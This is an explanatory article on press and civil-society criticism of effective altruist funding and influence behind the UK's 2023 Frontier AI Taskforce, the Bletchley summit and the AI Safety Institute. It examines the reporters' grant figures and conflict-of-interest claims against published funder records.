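# Press and civil-society criticism of effective altruist influence on UK frontier AI policy

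## Effective altruism, the taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In 2023 the British government changed its approach to artificial intelligence. In March ministers presented AI mainly as a source of growth that existing regulators could oversee. By November the government had hired researchers to test the most capable systems, and the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, was hosting an international summit at Bletchley Park on the gravest dangers of those systems. Politico Europe, several British outlets and some civil-society groups attributed part of the change to people and money connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with roots in Oxford. They also complained that ministers had stopped listening to researchers who study the harms AI already causes.

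### Effective altruism and the ideas around it

Effective altruism (EA) began around 2010. Its adherents use evidence and reasoning to try to find ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes its main institutions. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill led the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. In the United States, two former hedge-fund managers, Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, created GiveWell, which rates charities by what they achieve per dollar. The website 80,000 Hours gives career advice. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder with ties to the movement. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Going by surveys from around 2019, most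 members are white men in their twenties and thirties with university degrees, living in the US or Britain.

The rationalist community is distinct from effective altruism but shares many of its members. It grew around blogs such as LessWrong. Its members care about sound reasoning, and many also care about the dangers of advanced AI. One of its best-known figures is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher whose organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dates from 2000, about a decade before effective altruism. A person can belong to only one of the two communities, such as an effective altruist who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities but has never opened LessWrong, or a rationalist with no interest in philanthropy.

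Longtermism is the philosophical view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and a person can hold it without joining any group. MacAskill and Ord both defend it. MacAskill has insisted that it is compatible with any empirical view about how best to improve that future, so a longtermist need not work on AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a tyranny that everyone survives but that can never end. A person can worry about extinction without being a longtermist, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now.

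Longtermism helps explain why part of a movement that started with bed nets and deworming pills came to put AI first. Effective altruists usually compare causes by importance (how big a problem is), tractability (whether extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it). Longtermism greatly increases the importance of preventing extinction because it counts the people who could live in the future. If a grant of a few million dollars lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a surviving humanity went on to include another hundred billion people, the expected gain would be 100,000 lives, far more than the same money would save through malaria nets. But this calculation relies on guesses about the size of the future population and the effect of the grant, and no trial can check either. One effective altruist interviewed by Taillandier and colleagues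 called such figures "kind of like magic numbers".

In 2011 Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. He shared many of its staff's views about the danger of AI, but he saw that few people with relevant knowledge endorsed the organisation. Open Philanthropy reversed that judgement in 2015, after informal talks with researchers and investors who had publicly raised the alarm. Karnofsky credited an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had come to believe that no academic field held the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and people at MIRI. According to Taillandier and colleagues, Open Philanthropy put more than $270 million into safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023.

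Many effective altruists disliked the movement's turn towards existential risk. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work on poverty inspired many of them, had reservations about putting it ahead of helping the poor. A researcher at Open Philanthropy spoke of "a little bit of a disconnect" between the movement's leaders and everyone else. Calling someone an effective altruist therefore does not establish their views on AI, even if they accept the label.

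### The researchers of present harms

Other researchers study the harms that AI systems already cause. An algorithm may rank job applicants unfairly, a police force may scan faces in a crowd, or an employer may track staff with software that the staff cannot inspect. The people who work on these harms include computer scientists, lawyers, trade unionists and campaigners, and they tend to seek new laws and better enforcement of existing ones. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* gives two British examples from 2023. The Trades Union Congress set up its own AI taskforce to draft an employment bill, and the Labour MP Mick Whitley introduced a bill that would give workers a say in decisions affecting them and a right to know how their employers use their data.

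The two camps were at odds well before the British government took an interest. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan criticised effective altruists' interest in AI risk in 2015. In November 2022 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI, argued in *Wired* that the movement was promoting a dangerous idea of AI safety. Part of the quarrel is about evidence. Researchers of present harms can point to people whom a system has already hurt, while those who fear extinction have to argue from trends and from systems that nobody has built yet. The quarrel is also about money and attention. The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most tasks, as the sole focus. Its staff complain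 that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources" and suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

Effective altruists who prioritise AI answer that an unlikely event can still deserve a great deal of effort if it would be irreversible and affect everyone. This argument does not require them to deny present harms, and some people worry about both.

### From the white paper to the summit

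On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament. It set out five principles, including fairness and safety, for existing regulators to apply. Ministers planned no new legislation at first because they thought rigid rules would hold back innovation. The harms they named included discrimination and loss of privacy. They considered it premature to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

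The white paper, a long document about growth, regulators and public trust, mentions existential risk only in passing. In a box on risk assessment, officials wrote that a new central team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, and gave existential risks from AGI as an example. Politico Europe later said that the white paper dealt with existential risk in four words, which is a little ungenerous.

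Ministers first announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh, a March update of foreign and security policy, and funded it on 24 April. Its original purpose was largely industrial. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would build "sovereign" British capability in foundation models and spread their use through the economy and public services. Officials intended to spend it on computing infrastructure and public procurement. Donelan said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability so that businesses and the public would adopt the technology with confidence. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who chaired the government's research agency ARIA, advised ministers on the project until they found a chair.

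They chose Ian Hogarth, another investor. In April Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling on AI companies to slow their race towards AGI, which he called "God-like AI". He wanted some government oversight and more money for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both sides of the later argument could quote a passage from the extract in Longreads, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), in which Hogarth described two ways that AI could lead to disaster. One was already hurting particular groups of people, and the other "could rapidly affect all life on Earth". He illustrated the second with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the UN asks an AI system to deacidify the oceans and it succeeds, but uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. A post with the same title on the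 Effective Altruism Forum praised Hogarth for getting "a lot of things right", though this is not evidence that he belonged to the movement.

On 24 May Sunak met the heads of the three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they promised to work together on safe development. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology, *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). A week later more than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories did not have to endorse effective altruism or longtermism. In *Why Rishi Sunak is wary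 of regulating AI*, published in the *New Statesman* on 31 May, Hayward (2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch" and suggested that keeping the statement short was perhaps the only way to get everyone to sign.

On 7 June the UK government announced that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety. By the time Hogarth was appointed on 18 June, ministers were describing the job differently. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, they said a key focus in the coming months would be safety research before the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

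In the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) progress report of 7 September, Hogarth renamed the body to reflect its focus on "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and gave cyberattacks and biological weapons as the main worries. The department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience when Hogarth arrived in June. Eleven weeks later the team had, by Hogarth's count, more than fifty years of such experience between them. Hogarth also announced an advisory board and outside partners. Reporters later traced effective altruist grants to some of these partners.

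No 10, the Prime Minister's office, provided the mission and political backing. Sunak announced the summit, and Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became the taskforce's director. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the white paper, housed the taskforce and controlled its accounts. DSIT's most senior official was accountable for the spending and its ministers were accountable to Parliament. Its conflict-of-interest policy covered the taskforce's appointments. Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Ministers had promised the taskforce "agility and delegated authority" on the model of the Covid vaccine taskforce, so Hogarth had unusual freedom and access to the top of government, but the money remained under ordinary Treasury controls.

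The Bletchley summit took place on 1 and 2 November. Ministers had told Parliament in a statement beforehand that its aims included joint research on testing models and steps that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. Sunak and Donelan chaired the summit, and the taskforce's researchers opened it with demonstrations of what could go wrong. According to the AI Safety Institute, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they agreed that AI "poses significant risks". The EU also signed. The summit produced no binding rules, and the UK kept the white paper's approach of relying on existing regulators.

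### The institute

Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October, before the summit, according to Michelle Donelan's (2023) *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the chair of a House of Lords committee. The institute opened on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as the taskforce on "a permanent footing", but it took on only part of the taskforce's work. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported for Civil Service World that the institute took over safety research and the testing of models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the work on public-sector uses and British AI capability, which had been the taskforce's main purpose in April. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* overview set out the institute's mission, which was to "minimise surprise to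 the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

A Labour government took office in July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a conference in Munich. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described as a partnership with the Home Office.

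DSIT no longer runs the AI Security Institute. On 22 July 2026 the government divided DSIT's functions among other departments, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute now describes itself as part of that department. The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce" to drive overall AI strategy and growth. This new body is easy to confuse with the 2023 taskforce, especially because Ilott leads it, as Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

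### The three charges

Critics of the 2023 policy made three main charges. The first was that the government had taken its advice from one school of thought, whose members shared assumptions about which AI risks matter. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023), for example, alleged effective altruist ties and possible conflicts of interest among the taskforce's advisers. The second was that ministers had shut out people with other expertise, above all researchers of present harms and civil-society groups, and critics pointed to the Bletchley guest list. The third was that a focus on future catastrophe helps AI companies by drawing attention away from rules that would bind the products they already sell. *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, from the American research group the AI Now Institute, makes this argument and says that existential-risk concerns "often eclipsed" the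 material harms of corporate control over AI. Each charge needs its own evidence, because advisers could, for instance, have shared a school of thought without any company gaining from it.

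## British reporting on effective altruists and rationalists in politics before the taskforce

British journalists wrote about rationalists in Downing Street three years before the taskforce existed, and about effective altruists in the Labour Party from the autumn of 2022. These articles contain several of the arguments that critics made in 2023, and some of the same weaknesses.

### Dominic Cummings in No 10

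In January 2020 Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, advertised jobs in Downing Street in a post of almost 3,000 words on his personal blog. He wanted mathematicians, physicists, data scientists and "weirdos and misfits with odd skills", and told them to write to a Gmail address. The Daily Mail called the post "bizarre" and the Daily Mirror called it "bonkers", according to The Week's *Weirdos wanted*. No 10 had to explain that Cummings was only inviting expressions of interest and that the civil service would still appoint people in the usual way.

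The post opened with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Cummings identified as "AI Expert, Less Wrong etc". Cummings had also written about AGI safety on the same blog in March 2019. A New Statesman commentary on the advert was scathing about this sort of reading. It agreed that the civil service might need more technical expertise, but saw no imminent advances in the science of prediction that ministers could use, and questioned who in No 10 would read a memo on theoretical computer science. It argued that Cummings had not understood the ideas well enough to see that they would not help. It did not suggest that the ideas were dangerous or that any donor was promoting them.

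The recruitment drive soon led to a scandal. CNN (2020) reported that Andrew Sabisky, a 27-year-old contractor whom Cummings had hired, resigned in February 2020 after critics drew attention to his past comments supporting eugenics. Sabisky claimed to be a "superforecaster", a term for people who do unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Many rationalists are interested in forecasting, and the affair linked that interest to a row about eugenics.

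By July 2021 Cummings had left No 10 and was giving interviews about what had gone wrong. In *There's something familiar about Dominic Cummings's story*, Stephen Bush (2021) wrote that the whole project was underpinned by the ideas of a "rationalist right", which the blog Slate Star Codex called the "grey tribe". For further reading, he suggested an anonymous British blog, In The Sight of the Unwise, and a short book on the rationalists by Tom Chivers. Bush wrote that the people Cummings brought into Downing Street came mainly from this tradition, a strong claim that he gave no names to support. However, he blamed the failure on the personal shortcomings of Johnson and Cummings, and advised readers not to write off the rationalists.

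It is harder to say whether Cummings was also an effective altruist. Pogrund (2016), in *What the Vote Leave chief honestly thinks about Brexit*, called him "an advocate of effective altruism" while summarising his tweets. The context was a proposal to close the Department for International Development, give most of its money to charities that already worked well, and keep some for high-risk projects. Ritchie and Mitchell (2020), in *The UK as an Effective Altruist*, a note for a development think tank, called him "a champion" of effective altruism and gave no source. Neither piece quotes Cummings accepting the label. But in April 2023 the left-wing outlet Novara Media reported that Cummings had "described himself" as an advocate in 2016. Pogrund's article also used the word "advocate", but as the reporter's description.

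Bush found little that the Cummings project had achieved. The main exception was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research and is modelled on an American defence agency. Bush thought ARIA was a good idea, but also "low-hanging fruit" that practically everyone interested in innovation supported, which makes it poor evidence of a rationalist agenda. ARIA has a weak link to the taskforce, because Matt Clifford chaired the agency while advising ministers on the new body. Chairing an agency that Cummings wanted does not show that Clifford shared his views on AI.

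James Phillips came to No 10 through Dominic Cummings's call for "weirdos and misfits", and later told the Guardian that ministers had neglected the risks of AI. The recruitment drive therefore brought in at least one person who worried about AI and was willing to say so in public. But if Phillips was right, such people had not persuaded ministers, which is consistent with the March 2023 white paper, which mentioned existential risk only in passing. The influence of Cummings's recruits cannot on its own explain why the government changed course a few months later.

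### Labour for the Long Term

The next articles came from the left and concerned the opposition. Labour for the Long Term, a group that wanted the party to plan further ahead, launched at Labour's conference in September 2022. It introduced itself in LabourList's *Labour for the Long Term* (2022), which called for "cathedral thinking", after the medieval masons who began buildings they would not live to see finished. The group's priorities were future pandemics, war between great powers, and emerging technologies. On AI, it called for safety research and shared standards to hold technology companies to account, and it warned that badly designed systems could worsen social injustice or strengthen autocrats. The article does not mention effective altruism, but it says the group would focus on "neglected, important issues", and neglectedness and importance are two of the three tests that effective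 altruists use to compare causes.

Morgan Jones and David Klemperer, contributing editors of the Labour-leaning journal *Renewal*, went to the launch, then looked into the people behind it. *Does 'Longtermism' belong in Labour?* (Jones and Klemperer, 2022) reported that two-thirds of the group's advisory board and a significant share of its committee belonged to the effective altruism community. A Cambridge website said that the treasurer coordinated "an informal group of EAs involved with the Labour Party". One adviser worked for a research centre with ties to the movement and had submitted evidence to Parliament jointly with Nick Bostrom. An organiser for Effective Altruism UK had promoted the launch on the movement's forum.

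They also looked into the group's finances as far as they could. The register of MPs' interests showed that the group had given £30,000 to the office of Wes Streeting, then shadow health secretary, a month before it launched. The group was advertising for a manager at £35,000 to £50,000 a year, pro rata, and an event like its conference launch would normally cost about £5,000. Jones and Klemperer asked the organisers of other internal Labour groups about their budgets, and none had a budget close to this size.

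The committee replied that it was not an effective altruist organisation and that it welcomed a range of views. It said it had accepted donations only from "private individuals", whom it did not name, and none from any official effective altruism organisation. Those individuals could still have been effective altruists, but Jones and Klemperer did not identify any of them, so they could not show that the movement's money funded the group.

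Jones and Klemperer went furthest in suggesting that Labour for the Long Term might be a front group. Labour expels people who belong to centralised organisations, such as the Trotskyist group Socialist Appeal, that collect a share of their members' income and join the party to change its policy. Effective altruists also pledge a share of their income, usually a tenth, and several were organising inside the party under another name. The effective altruists interviewed for the article rejected the comparison. It is weaker than it looks, because the pledged money goes to charities rather than to a rival party organisation, and nothing in the article shows that anyone outside Labour for the Long Term gave it instructions. Jones and Klemperer also found the group's policy briefings "lucid and well researched" and placed its members among the more moderate longtermists. They wanted Labour members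 to know where the money and the ideas came from.

### The collapse of FTX

When that article came out, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was still one of the movement's largest funders. Jones and Klemperer wrote that he had pledged nearly all of his fortune of about $12 billion, and mentioned in brackets that regulators had begun to look at his businesses. In November 2022 his exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy as it emerged that he had used customers' deposits to pay his trading firm's debts. American prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. New Humanist noted in its winter 2024 issue that William MacAskill had persuaded Bankman-Fried, then a student, to make a lot of money and give it away.

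The collapse made existing criticism angrier. Jones and Klemperer had already asked whether Labour members should be wary of a rich and unelected movement. After the collapse, writers could also point to an alleged fraud by one of the movement's best-known donors, and a group that would not name its own donors looked worse.

Andrew Kersley's openDemocracy article *What is Labour for the Long Term* came out soon after the charges. It credited *Renewal* with first pointing out the group's resemblance to effective altruism, and based its case on historic links among board members, the group's choice of topics and its undisclosed funding. Kersley saw something "sinister" in the movement's efforts to grow, and quoted a member on its "Ponzi-ishness". As evidence, Kersley reported that Open Philanthropy had spent $234 million on building the community and $141.5 million on pandemic preparedness.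 Kersley called the second sum less than half the first, but it is about 60 per cent. Kersley also found that 20 of the 24 Russell Group universities, Britain's leading research universities, had or had once had an effective altruism society. Labour for the Long Term said it had no "affiliations or funding from groups related to Effective Altruism". None of the Labour MPs named in the article commented.

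Matteo Tiratelli (2023), a sociologist at University College London, looked beyond Labour in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, published by Novara Media on 7 April. Tiratelli reported that the all-party parliamentary group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers, had received £242,000 from donors including Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. An unnamed Cabinet Office source described a "revolving door" between the civil service and research centres close to the movement. Tiratelli's examples were a mentoring service for civil servants and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that two former civil servants had founded. Neither is one of the university research centres the source meant, and Tiratelli did not list people who had moved back and forth.

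Labour for the Long Term told Tiratelli that it did not "campaign for or align ourselves with 'longtermism'", or with effective altruism, and that its donors were Labour supporters giving in a personal capacity. To support this, it quoted Keir Starmer on making the world safer for the next generation.

The article was less hostile than its headline suggested. Tiratelli disclosed that he had given away a tenth of his income since 2014, and he thought most objections to effective altruism were either too abstract or too concerned with a fringe interested in eugenics and race science. He worried instead that the movement kept choosing neoliberal policies. He barely mentioned AI, and his main example was "street votes", a scheme to let residents of a street vote on new building, which Labour for the Long Term had adopted as a campaign.

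Novara corrected the article two weeks later. The first version had claimed that several of the movement's leaders had long known about Bankman-Fried's fraud, but *Time* had reported only that people warned them of "unethical, duplicitous, and negligent" behaviour. The first version also had Bankman-Fried telling a Vox journalist that effective altruism was a cover for fraud, when he had said that "the ethics stuff" was "mostly a front". Both mistakes overstated the evidence against the movement. Neither Kersley nor Tiratelli traced any FTX money to Labour for the Long Term.

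### Luke Kemp on effective altruism and democracy

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the most developed political argument. He became involved with effective altruism in Australia in 2017 and later grew disillusioned. He had also spoken at Labour for the Long Term's launch. In the weeks after FTX failed, Jones and Klemperer (2022) published their interview with him in *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and democracy*.

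Kemp began from the movement's basic aim. Anyone who wants to do the most good possible will sooner or later want power, and the state has more of it than any charity. So effective altruists fund think tanks that carry their ideas into government. Kemp's British example was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, whose two founders had, by Kemp's account, come to effective altruism through Toby Ord and then received the movement's money. They also seek access for their leading thinkers, and recruit students at elite universities who may hold public office one day. Kemp considered this last strategy potentially the most dangerous. (Kemp later commented to Politico on the secondment of think-tank staff to government.)

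None of this is undemocratic in itself, since trade unions and environmental charities also lobby ministers and hope their supporters will rise. Kemp saw "a clear clash" with democracy for two further reasons. The first was the movement's culture. Kemp described a community that defers to its leaders and trusts its big institutions without demanding a vote or much transparency, and said the leaders had ignored the reforms he and Carla Zoe Cremer proposed in their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk". Kemp thought most of those leaders were "epistocrats", people who think the most knowledgeable should govern, and that they tended to count themselves among the knowledgeable because they believed they had found the right way to think.

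The second reason was money. Kemp called effective altruism "by-and-large a form of long-range regulatory capture". In ordinary regulatory capture, a company pressures the regulator that oversees it. In Kemp's version, billionaires fund academics whose ideas suit them, those academics come to dominate their field, and governments later turn to that field for advice, without the billionaires having to ask officials for anything. To show how funding selects for certain ideas, Kemp imagined a MacAskill with the same talents who campaigned for bans on facial recognition and autonomous weapons, and for an end to economic growth. Kemp thought it "unquestionable" that the billionaires would not have backed him.

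That may well be true, but it is a counterfactual guess that nobody can check. Donors also choose causes because the arguments persuade them, and the interview offers no way to tell those donors from self-interested ones. Kemp's evidence about the leaders' attitude to democracy was personal experience from years in the field, which has some value but is not a survey. Kemp also said that longtermists would research how to make AI safe but would not consider a moratorium on developing it, which suited their donors in technology. That claim was out of date by 2024, when New Humanist, a magazine unsympathetic to the movement, reported that some longtermists were calling for a pause.

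Kemp did not want the left to shun effective altruists. Kemp used GiveWell, thought the movement might have done more good than harm so far, and credited it with starting important conversations about catastrophic risk. But Kemp also thought it needed to become more democratic and less reliant on billionaires.

In 2022, the critics had no public body that they could accuse effective altruists of capturing. The *Renewal*, openDemocracy and Novara articles used registers of interests, grant totals, job adverts and biographies to show that people with ties to effective altruism were paying for access to politics, but they could not point to a decision that resulted from that access. Labour was out of power, and the only adviser anyone found worked for the shadow health secretary. All-party groups have no official powers. Cummings had had real power, but nobody had linked him to a change in AI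 policy. Tiratelli's article came out before the taskforce had a budget or a chair, and so before reporters could look up the employers and funders of its staff, advisers and partners.

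## How reporters traced effective altruist money to the taskforce

Hogarth's progress report of 7 September 2023 named the taskforce's advisers, researchers and partner organisations. Reporters could then look up who had paid for these people's earlier work, and they did so in two investigations before the summit opened.

### The two investigations

Laurie Clarke published the first of these reports in Politico Europe that September, under the headline *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. Clarke linked the Prime Minister's shift towards catastrophic risk to people close to effective altruism, and reported that three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had donors from the movement.

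In October The Citizens, a non-profit that reports on democracy, data and disinformation, published *Cronyism: AI Summit Edition*. It profiled three of the taskforce's advisers, Paul Christiano, Yoshua Bengio and Matt Clifford, and one of its researchers, David Krueger. The group argued that "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" explained why the summit would concentrate on distant dangers. Byline Times brought the findings to a wider audience in a shorter version, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which referred readers to Clarke's article for more on the partners.

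Much of the reporters' work was matching names in government announcements to grants. The main funders of AI safety research publish their grants online, usually with the recipient, the sum and a line about the purpose, so a reporter can search for each name on the funders' websites. The Citizens also used business news, blog posts and company announcements, and linked to many of them.

Anyone can repeat the search, which makes these articles easier to check than most reporting on political influence. But it only finds money from donors who publish their grants, so it will miss private gifts and consultancy fees. Effective altruist funders are unusually open about where their money goes, so the search will tend to find more of their money than anyone else's.

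### The taskforce's partners

The four partners Clarke counted were the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center, the Collective Intelligence Project and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. Clarke found that the first three had effective altruist donors. The Frontier AI Taskforce's progress report also mentioned Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, and RAND, an American think tank, as groups the taskforce would be "engaging with", bringing the total number of outside organisations to six. Redwood also had money from one of the same donors, so including it would have strengthened Clarke's point.

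Clarke reported that the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, had received $5.2 million. This matches the grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022 recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. Open Philanthropy also gave the centre $1,433,000 for a fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and some competition prizes at a machine-learning conference in 2022. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna pay for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, records a third grant of $4,025,729 in April 2023. By the time Clarke's article came out, Open Philanthropy had awarded the centre about $10.6 million, twice the published figure, though the April grant may not have been online yet.

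Open Philanthropy, the centre's largest known effective altruist donor, was also ending its support in the month before the summit, while the centre was helping the taskforce to reach the wider scientific community. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* records a last payment of $1,866,559, meant to cover roughly a year of running costs. Good Ventures gave no reason. Neither investigation could have reported the decision to end funding when it went to press, but that decision counts against any account in which the donor and the centre were working to a common plan.

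Clarke listed three sums for the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano co-founded: $1.5 million, $1.25 million and $3.25 million. The first is the total of two grants that Open Philanthropy lists, $265,000 and $1,250,000. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* dates them to March and November 2022. The largest sum corresponds to $3,247,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023).

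The remaining $1.25 million matches both the larger Open Philanthropy grant and a grant from Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation, which the centre said after FTX's bankruptcy that it would return. Adding Clarke's three sums together would therefore either count one grant twice or include money the centre had promised to give back. However, an earlier round, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022), included another $2,179,000 for the centre. Without the FTX grant, the two funders' lists total about $6.9 million.

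The taskforce's partner was ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became a separate organisation, METR. Of the $6.9 million, only the $3,247,000 grant was specifically for this team. The rest went to the centre as a whole, which also did theoretical research on alignment.

The Collective Intelligence Project received a much smaller grant, $300,000 for general support in the same 2023 round. It develops new ways for the public to take part in governing technology, and two of its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, were to help the taskforce design "social evaluations" of AI models. When Siddarth, Huang and Wang launched the project, they posted "an explicit invitation to collaborate" to the effective altruist community on the Effective Altruism Forum. The invitation does not establish that they belonged to that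 community, and may suggest that they did not.

Both the $3,247,000 and the $300,000 came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Calling this effective altruist money is a judgement, but a reasonable one, because Tallinn has funded some of the movement's own institutions. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists $675,000 of his money for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker then run through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and $171,000 for the all-party parliamentary group that Tiratelli later wrote about. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports groups with no obvious connection to the movement, including a psychology laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and a campaign for different voting systems.

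The fund has six recommenders, who each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. Software then simulates how the money would be divided if the donor trusted one recommender or another. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the donor sets the final amounts. The fund designed this process to favour applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. A $300,000 grant to the Collective Intelligence Project could therefore reflect one recommender's enthusiasm.

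### The grants to David Krueger

Krueger was an assistant professor at Cambridge who led a research group on deep learning and alignment. The taskforce had brought him in to help plan its research before the summit. Byline Times reported that he had "personally received approximately $2.3M from EA bodies".

According to The Citizens, Open Philanthropy had made two grants, of $1 million and $250,000. The Citizens also listed grants from three other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $880,000, the Long-Term Future Fund $200,000 and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000, which brought the total to $2.34 million.

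The word "personally" is wrong, or at least badly misleading. Open Philanthropy describes the $250,000 as a four-year grant to Cambridge in America, a charity that raises money for the university, to support Krueger's machine-learning research. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) describes the Long-Term Future Fund's grant as "up to $200,000" for doctoral students and computing at Krueger's new laboratory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to the research group also went through Cambridge in America. Such money pays for students, staff and machines under the university's supervision, and academics do not take it home.

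A research grant still benefits the academic who wins it. A new professor with over $2 million can recruit a larger group, publish more and build a reputation sooner, and has some reason to stay on good terms with funders who might renew the grant. Reporters could fairly have told readers this. But a grant is a different kind of interest from a personal payment, and conflict-of-interest rules normally treat the two differently. The Citizens had written only that Krueger "has received significant funding", though under a heading about "EA bankrolling". The Byline Times version added the word "personally".

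The Citizens' total was probably too low. It included $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for Krueger's group, but the fund announced $1,000,000 in 2021. The announcement lists recommended grants, some of which the fund says may never go through, so Cambridge might have received only $880,000. The Citizens also missed $140,050 that Open Philanthropy gave to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that helps university researchers, for its collaboration with Krueger. Using the $1,000,000 figure and adding the Open Philanthropy grant brings the total to about $2.6 million.

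The $1 million from Open Philanthropy is harder to check because The Citizens did not say when it was given or which institution received it. It may have been part of a larger award. In April 2022, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects at universities including Toronto, Stanford and Princeton, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records that sum as a single entry.

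### The conflict-of-interest findings

Krueger's profile was about effective altruist money. Most of the other three concerned technology companies. The Citizens ran the two together, under a general claim that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest". They come apart fairly easily:

| Person | Money linked to effective altruism | Technology-company interests |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | $2.34 million in research grants | None listed |
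| Paul Christiano | Grants to the Alignment Research Center; $5 million from FTX's fund to Ought, where Christiano was a director | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; any remaining stake unknown |
| Yoshua Bengio | $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy to Mila, his research institute | $10 million from Google to Mila; a share of $10 million that the software company ServiceNow agreed to pay to key staff |
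| Matt Clifford | None listed | Investment in Entrepreneur First, Clifford's company, by two founders of DeepMind |

Christiano is the only one of the four with substantial interests on both sides. Christiano ran a team at OpenAI and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. At the time, Christiano shared a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who by 2023 was advising the Alignment Research Center. The Citizens learned of the 2017 ties from Open Philanthropy's own account of the grant, which listed them under "relationship disclosures". These ties raise the question of whether Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI fairly in 2017, but they have little to do with a British policy adopted six years later.

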